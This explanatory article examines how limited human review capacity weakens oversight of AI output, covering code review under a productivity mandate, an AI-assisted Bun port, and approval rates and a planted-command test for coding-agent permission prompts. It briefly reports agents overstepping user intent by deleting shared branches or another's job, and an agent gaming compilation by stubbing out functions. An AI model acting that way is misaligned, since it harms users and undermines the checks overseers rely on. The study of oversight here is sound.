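# Human review capacity as a limit on the oversight of AI output

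## What human review is and how its capacity is counted

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Its most familiar form is approval, in which a person has to accept the system's output, such as a piece of code, a loan application score or a draft letter, before it takes effect. Some laws require oversight, including the European Union's AI Act (Article 14), and organisations rely on it heavily even where the law doesn't require it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line) and found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

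An AI system can produce text and code far faster than a person can read them, and its owner can run many copies at once. If a person must approve the output, there may be more of it than people can read. The effect on oversight depends partly on how much output there is compared with how much people can read, and partly on what happens to their attention when nearly everything they review is fine.

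### Review, sign-off and monitoring

Review means examining an output closely enough to find any fault it has. Sign-off is recorded approval of the output, whether or not anyone reviewed it, and rubber-stamping is sign-off without review. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in applications built on language models, makes the same distinction between "ceremonial" and "substantive" review. It adds that researchers have repeatedly warned that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or when the output is fluent enough.

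*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, gives Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example. The scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

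Engineers distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves each item, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the process and steps in when something looks wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight broadly enough to include both, and measures its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is overseeing a single output, while a system designer who watches for declining accuracy, and eventually retrains the system, is overseeing its performance across many cases.

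The choice between approval and monitoring matters for capacity because approval work grows with every item, whereas one person can monitor a process of almost any size. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each agent action as already under strain and notes a move towards graduated autonomy, in which operators match the kind of oversight to the length and stakes of the task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that monitoring depends on a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Some of the harm may also happen before anybody reacts to that signal.

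### Load, capacity and coverage

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reduces the reading problem to three quantities. V is the number of items that need review in a given period. L is the reviewer time that one item needs for review at the required depth. C, the review capacity, is the reviewer time available in the same period. The review load is V × L, and people can properly review everything only if

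V × L ≤ C.

Coverage is the share of the load that capacity can meet, C/(V × L), with a ceiling of 1.

Suppose an office receives 100 AI-drafted items a day and each needs 15 minutes of review, which adds up to 25 hours of work. One reviewer who reads for 8 hours without a break can do 32% of that. The reviewer can either read 32 items properly and leave 68 unread, or spend 4.8 minutes on each of the 100. Full coverage would take four people. If the AI system then doubles its output, one reviewer can do 16% of the work, an equal split allows 2.4 minutes per item, and full coverage takes seven people.

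V is easy to count. L is harder, and Naito divides it into three kinds of work. Triage is deciding what sort of statement a passage is (a factual report, an inference, an opinion or a calculation) and therefore which standard applies to it. Judgement is evaluating the passage by that standard. Response is whatever follows, such as drafting a reasoned rejection or writing a software patch. A more accurate AI system tends to reduce only judgement, largely because reviewers check less when errors are rare. Response grows with the number of outputs that people accept.

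Better accuracy therefore does not guarantee fewer harmful approvals. In an example of Naito's, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency, and harmful approvals rise by half even though better screening halves the agency's error rate. A system's accuracy also does not determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement called READY in which two systems 0.3 points apart in unaided accuracy needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same reliability target of 76%.

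L also depends on what someone in the institution decides to count as proper review. If the office in the example cuts its standard from fifteen minutes to five, coverage rises from 32% to 96% with the same reviewer and the same items. Fatigue and overload also reduce effective capacity, C, below the hours on the rota. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions and derives from it how soon a compounding load outgrows hiring. The inequality is useful for bookkeeping even without that theorem. Coverage below 1 means that some items go unread or half-read, though even full coverage means only that there was time to read them.

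### Approval, override and detection rates

The easiest figures to collect come from reviewers' sign-offs. The approval rate is the share of items that reviewers approve, and the override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that they change or reject. The detection rate, which is the share of faulty items that reviewers catch, shows whether they are rubber-stamping. The other two rates can't show this, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything from a nearly faultless system.

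The invented figures below make the point for 1,000 recommendations, each of which a reviewer either approves or overrides.

| Reviewer and system | Faulty items | Items overridden | Faults caught | Approval rate | Override rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, reliable system | 10 | 10 | 10 | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Hurried reviewer, unreliable system | 100 | 10 | 10 | 99% | 1% | 10% |
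| Reviewer who overrides ten items at random, unreliable system | 100 | 10 | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Careful reviewer, unreliable system | 100 | 90 | 90 | 91% | 9% | 90% |

Three of these reviewers have identical approval and override rates. One of them lets no faults through, one lets through 90 and one 99.

Real figures are ambiguous in the same way. Spanish police use the VioGén system to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If VioGén were wrong in 5% of cases and officers corrected exactly those, the 95% would reflect perfect review. If it were wrong in 20%, at least three quarters of its mistakes would have gone uncorrected. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask whether officers exercise their own judgement, and it doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

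*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. On this view, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. The rule only works over a large number of items. If a system errs once in 1,000 items, a reviewer of 200 items has an 82% chance of never seeing an error. The rule also fails to catch a reviewer who overrides at random.

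The detection rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, using a framework from the psychology of perception that counts false alarms as well as hits and misses. A full assessment of a reviewer needs both detections and false alarms, but only detection matters for the narrower question of whether anyone is really reading.

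Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which items were faulty, and in ordinary work nobody knows this. Suppose reviewers check V items in each period, a share p of those items contain an error, and the detection rate is d. As Naito points out, V × p × (1 − d) errors then go undetected in each period, and the institution sees only the V × p × d that its reviewers caught. For example, if 50 of 1,000 items contain errors and the detection rate is 80%, reviewers catch 40 and miss 10. If they tire and the rate falls to 40%, they catch 20 and miss 30. A manager looking at the log sees the number of errors halve and may well conclude that the AI system has improved.

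One way to measure detection is to plant known faults among the real items and count how many the reviewers find. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these seeded errors canaries and regard a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgement. X-ray screening has an established version, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threat items at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the operator whether they caught them. A seeded test measures detection only for the kinds of fault its designers thought to plant.

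Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran such a test on people supervising a coding agent. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six small Python tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a silent defect. The code broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input, but it passed the automatic checks that the participant had to run before handing the work over. Participants were told plainly in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality.

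Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable cases, a detection rate of 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, depending on the fault, so a detection rate applies only to a particular reviewer and kind of error. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people.

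### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Those participants had only six tasks each and no backlog, so a shortage of hours is unlikely to explain the misses. A more likely explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. People who accept a computer's solution as correct tend to ignore evidence against it or never look for any, and time pressure makes this worse. Expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for written patient cases. The clinicians chose less accurately when software gave a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation.

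The problem is older than AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and flight decks, where designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to a human operator. Much of that work was monitoring, which people do badly. The paper cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An operator will not watch a system closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

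Bainbridge saw a worse irony in that the plant's owners installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, and then asked the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task"; the operator could at most judge whether the decisions looked acceptable.

The half-hour limit does not transfer directly to AI output, because someone reading a draft or a code change can stop, go back and test a doubtful point, which an operator watching a live process often cannot do. The effect of a smooth record does seem to transfer. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap survived a statistical adjustment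 for that. If the result holds up, one uneventful task is enough to undo most of the alertness that a visible failure creates.

Moving people from approval to monitoring therefore reduces their workload but gives them the job Bainbridge thought they were least suited to. One response is to seed errors so that reviewers encounter faults more often. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the rate of computer failure would teach operators to distrust the machine. Telling reviewers immediately which faults were planted, as Threat Image Projection does, should reduce that distrust.

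### Queueing, skipping and skimming

A reviewer with more work than hours can let the queue grow, skip items, or read less of each.

Queueing preserves the quality of review but delays decisions, and everyone waiting for one notices the delay. In the office with 100 items a day and one reviewer, 68 items go unread each day. After 20 working days the backlog is 1,360 items, which would take the same reviewer more than eight weeks to read even if nothing new arrived.

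Skipping some items keeps the work moving but leaves those items unreviewed. If the reviewer picks 32 of the 100 at random and catches 80% of the faults in those, they catch about 26% of the faults in the whole pile. Choosing the riskiest items does better if someone can identify them before reading them. The EDPS accepts sampling where volume is high, but cautions that the decisions have usually taken effect by the time anyone looks at the sample, and that people whose cases fall outside it may suffer errors that nobody finds.

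How much skimming weakens a review depends on the faults present. A reviewer may spot a wrong name in 4.8 minutes but miss a flawed exception clause that takes fifteen to work through. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the comparison overstates what longer reading alone would achieve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that drop while approval rates stay constant. Practice or easier items can also produce that pattern, but it is a reasonable trigger for a seeded test. Naito expects some reviewers who skim to rely on cues outside the content, such as the submitter's affiliation or reputation.

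Skimming is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because every item is still signed on time. Naito observes that reviewers in overloaded institutions go on approving items and reporting throughput as before. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists among its concerns oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Formal rules can make this worse. If reviewers must meet a deadline and sign every item, they can't let items queue or openly skip them, so they can only spend less time on each one, or no time at all, which is rubber-stamping.

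## Code review at a company that doubled its output

Queueing, skipping and skimming are easier to observe in software than in most work, because programmers review one another's code and their tools log each step. On GitHub, the most widely used site for managing code, a programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, which shows the lines to be added or removed and briefly describes the purpose of the change. Automatic tests run on the new code. Colleagues can comment on particular lines, ask for revisions or approve the change, and then someone merges it into the program. Many teams require approval from at least one colleague before merging.

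*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists finding defects as one purpose of review, along with spreading knowledge of the code, training newcomers, keeping the team aware of changes, and governance. Review was often light even before AI agents. Michael Fagan of IBM described formal code inspections in 1976, but a 2013 study cited in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found few reviewers per change, brief discussions and quick approvals.

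### The mandate and its measured effect

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's internal records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The unnamed company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

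Output doubled in April 2026, ten months after the email. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month. By the mandate's measure, output was 2.31 times its earlier level. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

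Some of this growth might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI tools. Developers started at different times, which made it possible to subtract whatever was happening to everyone in the same month. Their preferred model for developer i in month t is

log(PRs_it) = α_i + γ_t + β × AI_it + ε_it

where α_i is the developer's usual level of output, γ_t captures anything that affected the whole company that month, AI_it is 1 if the developer used AI tools and 0 if not, and ε_it is the remaining variation. The effect of AI is β. If an adopter's output rises by half while colleagues whose AI use did not change produce a fifth more, the model credits AI with a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

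A version that also counts accumulated use gives a gain of about 12% when a developer starts using the tools and a total gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. Little changed at the date of the mandate. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, and because two stricter estimators put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once in early 2026, so the comparison cannot show how much of it came from AI.

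He and his colleagues consider the company close to a best case because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so they treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. Pull requests are also only a proxy for productivity. These doubts matter less for review, because reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

### What the reviewers did

The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, faster than output per developer, because the company also had more active developers. The number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many to review. The records show all three responses to overload.

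| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

As the first row shows, the share of changes that no colleague reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Within months of the mandate, automated review covered more changes than human review did. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval alone.

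The figures for commented reviews fit a simple capacity limit fairly well. If each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for close reading, 1.5 times the reviewers facing 3.1 times the volume could closely read a share 48% as large as before. The share with a written comment fell to 54% of its earlier level. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have approved most of the extra work without discussing it. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so this is evidence of skimming but not proof.

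Queues also formed. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a commented review initially took at least 63 hours from first commit (a saved step of work) to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was around 73 in 2026. The threshold for all merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours and then fell, but only because fewer changes were going through close review. A manager who watched only the overall figure could have concluded that reviewers had caught up.

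AI-authored changes also seem to need somewhat more work from each reviewer. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Both results suggest that L, the reviewer time each item needs, did not fall to compensate for the rise in volume.

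### From code to releases

If people can't review code as fast as AI writes it, the shortage might also limit how much software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for such a limit among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared what the two did next. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. Using all three had these combined effects:

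| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, and name reviewing pull requests and launching apps as examples. Their model combines the output of each stage with human effort at the next, using a standard formula from economics:

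Y = [a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here X is the input from the previous stage, H is human effort, Y is the output, and a is the weight on X. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort. If the weights are equal and X, H and Y all start at 1, doubling X alone raises Y by 21%, and even unlimited X raises it by only 26%.

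The estimated elasticity is consistent with a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues derived it from the shrinking gains themselves, so it isn't independent evidence of what causes them. Much of the shrinkage also happens too early for coworkers' review to explain it. The gain falls from 17.3 times for lines of code to 2.5 times for pull requests, and coworkers normally don't see the code until a pull request exists. Part of that fall may only mean that AI writes wordier code, and part may come from developers checking and discarding their own agents' work.

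Review could contribute to the later fall from 2.5 times to 1.3, but so could decisions about what to build and when to ship it, and one release can contain more changes than before. Demand may also matter. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months.

The company with the mandate is a useful comparison because its reviewers were overloaded, yet its merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. The company kept up its output by reviewing less. Volunteer maintainers of open-source projects are under less pressure to accept changes they haven't read, so review may hold back more work there. For now, review is one of several plausible causes of the gap.

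### How many agent pull requests go unreviewed

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark, and a rough sign of popularity). They found no recorded human review for 84% of them. This includes 61% with no recorded review from either humans or AI, and 23% where only AI reviewers had commented. People had taken part in the remaining 16%. The claim that about 61% of agents' pull requests get no human review comes from misreading this study, since it leaves out the pull requests that only AI reviewed.

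Someone may have looked at some of the pull requests in the 84%. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't identify silent approvals. Silent approvals covered about half of all pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, so Duma and colleagues may have missed many.

The comparison with human authors is also less alarming than the headline, because in projects that had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by humans. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people.

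Review practice has also changed quickly. Agarwal and colleagues studied merged pull requests in 2,860 public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-authored ones had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-authored ones.

Their definition of human review is broad, however, because it includes comments by the pull request's own author. For agent code, that is usually the person who gave the agent the task. In the average project, review by the author alone accounted for 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests and 21.5% of human-authored ones. The person who gave the agent the task did not write the code and may read it with fresh eyes, but probably wants to merge it. If that person counts as an independent reviewer, agent code gets more independent review than human code; otherwise it gets much less. Agarwal and colleagues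 make this point and say their data cannot settle which reading is right.

Individual reviewers may also become less strict with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human-authored pull requests in the same projects declined over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

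Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. This argument is weak because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. They had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be reasonable if it did. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing what share of defects reviewers catch.

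Companies such as Faros AI and LinearB, which sell software for measuring engineering teams, publish their own statistics on review, but these deserve less weight than the academic studies. A vendor's customers are not a random sample of software teams, outsiders usually can't check the data or definitions, and the vendor gains if readers decide they have a problem its product can measure. Raw telemetry also doesn't separate the causes of a change. At the company with the mandate, a dashboard would have shown a 2.09-fold increase in output per developer, but a comparison between colleagues linked only a 1.46-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI.

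Academics rely on company data too. Demirer and colleagues used internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but they describe their matching method and ran placebo tests on coding tools that do not use AI. Another academic paper, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), tries to challenge an industry claim that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments once a team turns on AI review. It reports that people merged 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by humans, but these merge rates don't show how many pull requests received human comments.

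### Reading time and the Bun port

A common rule of thumb puts careful code inspection at 200 to 400 lines an hour. The calculations below assume 400, the fast end of the range, and every total would double at 200. The true rate depends on the code and the reader.

At the company with the mandate, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. A colleague would have needed 13 hours a month to read all of those changes once in early 2025 and 31 hours in April 2026, or about 8% and 20% of a 160-hour working month. Developers could therefore, in principle, have read every change if they had been willing to spend that much time on it.

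In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes converting Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once. This is an insider's account, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who was using one of its unreleased models.

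Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days. The change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours to read at the same rate. Finishing within the 11 days would have taken 29 people reading eight hours a day. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would have taken 195 readers.

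Sumner read "a lot of the code" beside the Zig original, but relied mainly on other checks. The most important was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests making almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only after confirming that the whole suite passed on all six supported platforms, that the tests were really running, and that none had been skipped or deleted.

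Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, was a second check. In most Rust code, it rejects several kinds of memory error that had repeatedly caused crashes in Bun. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code. They saw only the proposed change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. How far such AI reviewers can be trusted is a separate question.

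Sumner focused mostly on the process. Before the full run, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guides and tried the method on three files. During the run, Sumner watched the output for signs of trouble. At one point, Claude interpreted an instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. This was monitoring in the sense used earlier, and it worked partly because the fault was easy to notice and kept recurring.

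The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction placed inside a check, but Rust removed the check, along with the instruction, from the version built for users and not from the one built for developers. A person comparing the Zig and Rust code side by side could easily have missed this too, so having people read all the code would not necessarily have caught every fault the tests missed.

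Bun could rely so heavily on tests because the old program already defined correct behaviour. A new feature has no earlier version to match, and its tests cover only what somebody thought to specify. This is how the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment got through. Much of the added work at the company with the mandate was new features, so Bun's success is weak evidence that tests could replace reading the code there.

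### Faults that revert rates miss

At the company with the mandate, human review decreased, but the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. This could mean that the lost review had been doing little good, or that automated review had adequately replaced it.

The evidence has some weight, because if reviewers had been stopping many serious defects, their partly withdrawing should have caused breakages that developers had to undo quickly. He and colleagues therefore interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim that quality held steady, and they note that their measures miss defects, outages and poor maintainability.

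A revert requires someone to notice a fault and decide to remove the change. The revert rate is therefore the share of changes that are faulty multiplied by the share of faulty changes that developers later undo. If 4% of changes are faulty and developers undo a quarter of those, the revert rate is 1%. If faults double to 8% and developers undo only an eighth, the rate is still 1%. The share of faulty changes that developers undo plausibly falls when fewer people know the code well enough to recognise a fault, though nobody measured that share at this company.

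The faults most likely to escape are those that cause no immediate, traceable failure. A security hole may do no harm until an attacker finds it. A slow memory leak or a mistake on rare inputs may surface months later, after other changes depend on the faulty code and make it hard to remove. The company's output rose most steeply in early 2026 and the records end in April, so such faults had little time to appear. Fast growth also lowers the revert rate, because each month's reverts mostly undo work from earlier months, when output was smaller, but are divided by the current month's larger output.

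Developers also often fix a bug without reverting the change that caused it. Bun's team did this with the 19 regressions from its port, so a count of reverted changes would miss all of them. At the company with the mandate, the modelled effect of AI use by April 2026 was a 2.6-fold increase in bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with a 1.8-fold increase in all pull requests. AI-written code may have contained more bugs, or developers may have been clearing a backlog of old ones.

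He and colleagues tried to separate the two by examining what authors did in the week after merging an AI-authored change. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. A direct test put the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, well within chance, which suggests that authors were busier in general rather than mainly fixing bugs. The test would miss a repair made by a colleague, in another repository, or after the 14 days covered by its longest version.

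The measure does not cover the other purposes of review. A colleague who no longer reads a change doesn't learn how the new code works, even when the code is correct. This becomes a problem later, when someone has to modify or repair a part of the program that no one on the team has read.

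## Permission prompts in coding agents

Programmers review code after it is written, and a team can usually undo a bad change. A coding agent may also delete files, install software or send data to another computer while it works, and some of those actions are irreversible. Coding agents therefore use permission prompts, which pause the agent, show the action it is about to take and wait for the user to allow or refuse it. Developers then have to check both the agent's code and its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether people who review code carefully also look closely at the prompts.

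Most of the published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes a manual mode in which Claude Code reads project files freely but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Manual mode was the default for most users until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls it a safe default but says it kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

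### Why agents ask and what users see

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists four ways an agent can end up taking a dangerous action. It may go beyond what the user wanted while trying to help, misjudge how far an action's effects will reach, follow malicious instructions hidden in something it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice.

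The company's incident log includes several cases of overeager help. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

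A prompt lets the user stop such an action if they can tell what it will do, but that is often difficult. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line, which is less informative than a preview of a file edit or a written plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. User review was part of the problem in 105 of the 290 reports that paper examines. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of the 105, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both.

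Time is a smaller obstacle to reviewing permission prompts than to reviewing code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 20 seconds each, 200 prompts would take 67 minutes, which a developer could spare. But the prompts interrupt other work and reduce the speed that made the agent attractive. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

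### Approval rates and standing permissions

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't establish fatigue by itself. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that fatigue got worse either, because the models, the users and the mix of actions that triggered a prompt could all have changed in those five months.

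Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. This suggests that many users engage when the question is large enough to be worth reading. However, a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and once they have accepted one, most of the commands needed to carry it out should be acceptable too. The gap therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users approve.

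By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because a Python program can delete files or send data just as easily. The share who had effectively given the agent free use of the command line was almost half if those percentages refer to all active users, or about 24% if they refer only to users with a rule.

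Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Many people believe they reliably notice the few permission prompts that deserve attention. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Asked how they handled prompts in general, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

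### A planted command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured detection directly in the study it published in August. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval had no effect.

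Anthropic compared the testers with its classifier, an AI model that judges each action in place of the user. The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked it in 937, or 89.0%. These are detection rates, unlike the approval figures. With a sample this large, chance would shift the human figure by only about two percentage points in either direction.

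Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers therefore added 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's rate alone, even though they had to answer every prompt in every session.

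The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the same commands seem to have been hard for both. This can also happen when several AI reviewers check the same work.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the testers' decline, but the two figures describe different people because each tester saw only one planted command. Unless the vendor randomised the position of that command, the later group may have included more testers who clicked through quickly, since they would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and this could account for some of the decline.

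Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. They may not have understood the commands, or they may already have been in the habit of approving everything. Late in the session, they refused 5% of the dangerous commands, close to the 3% of prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse. If testers refused harmless prompts about that often, they were by then barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

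### How far the result applies

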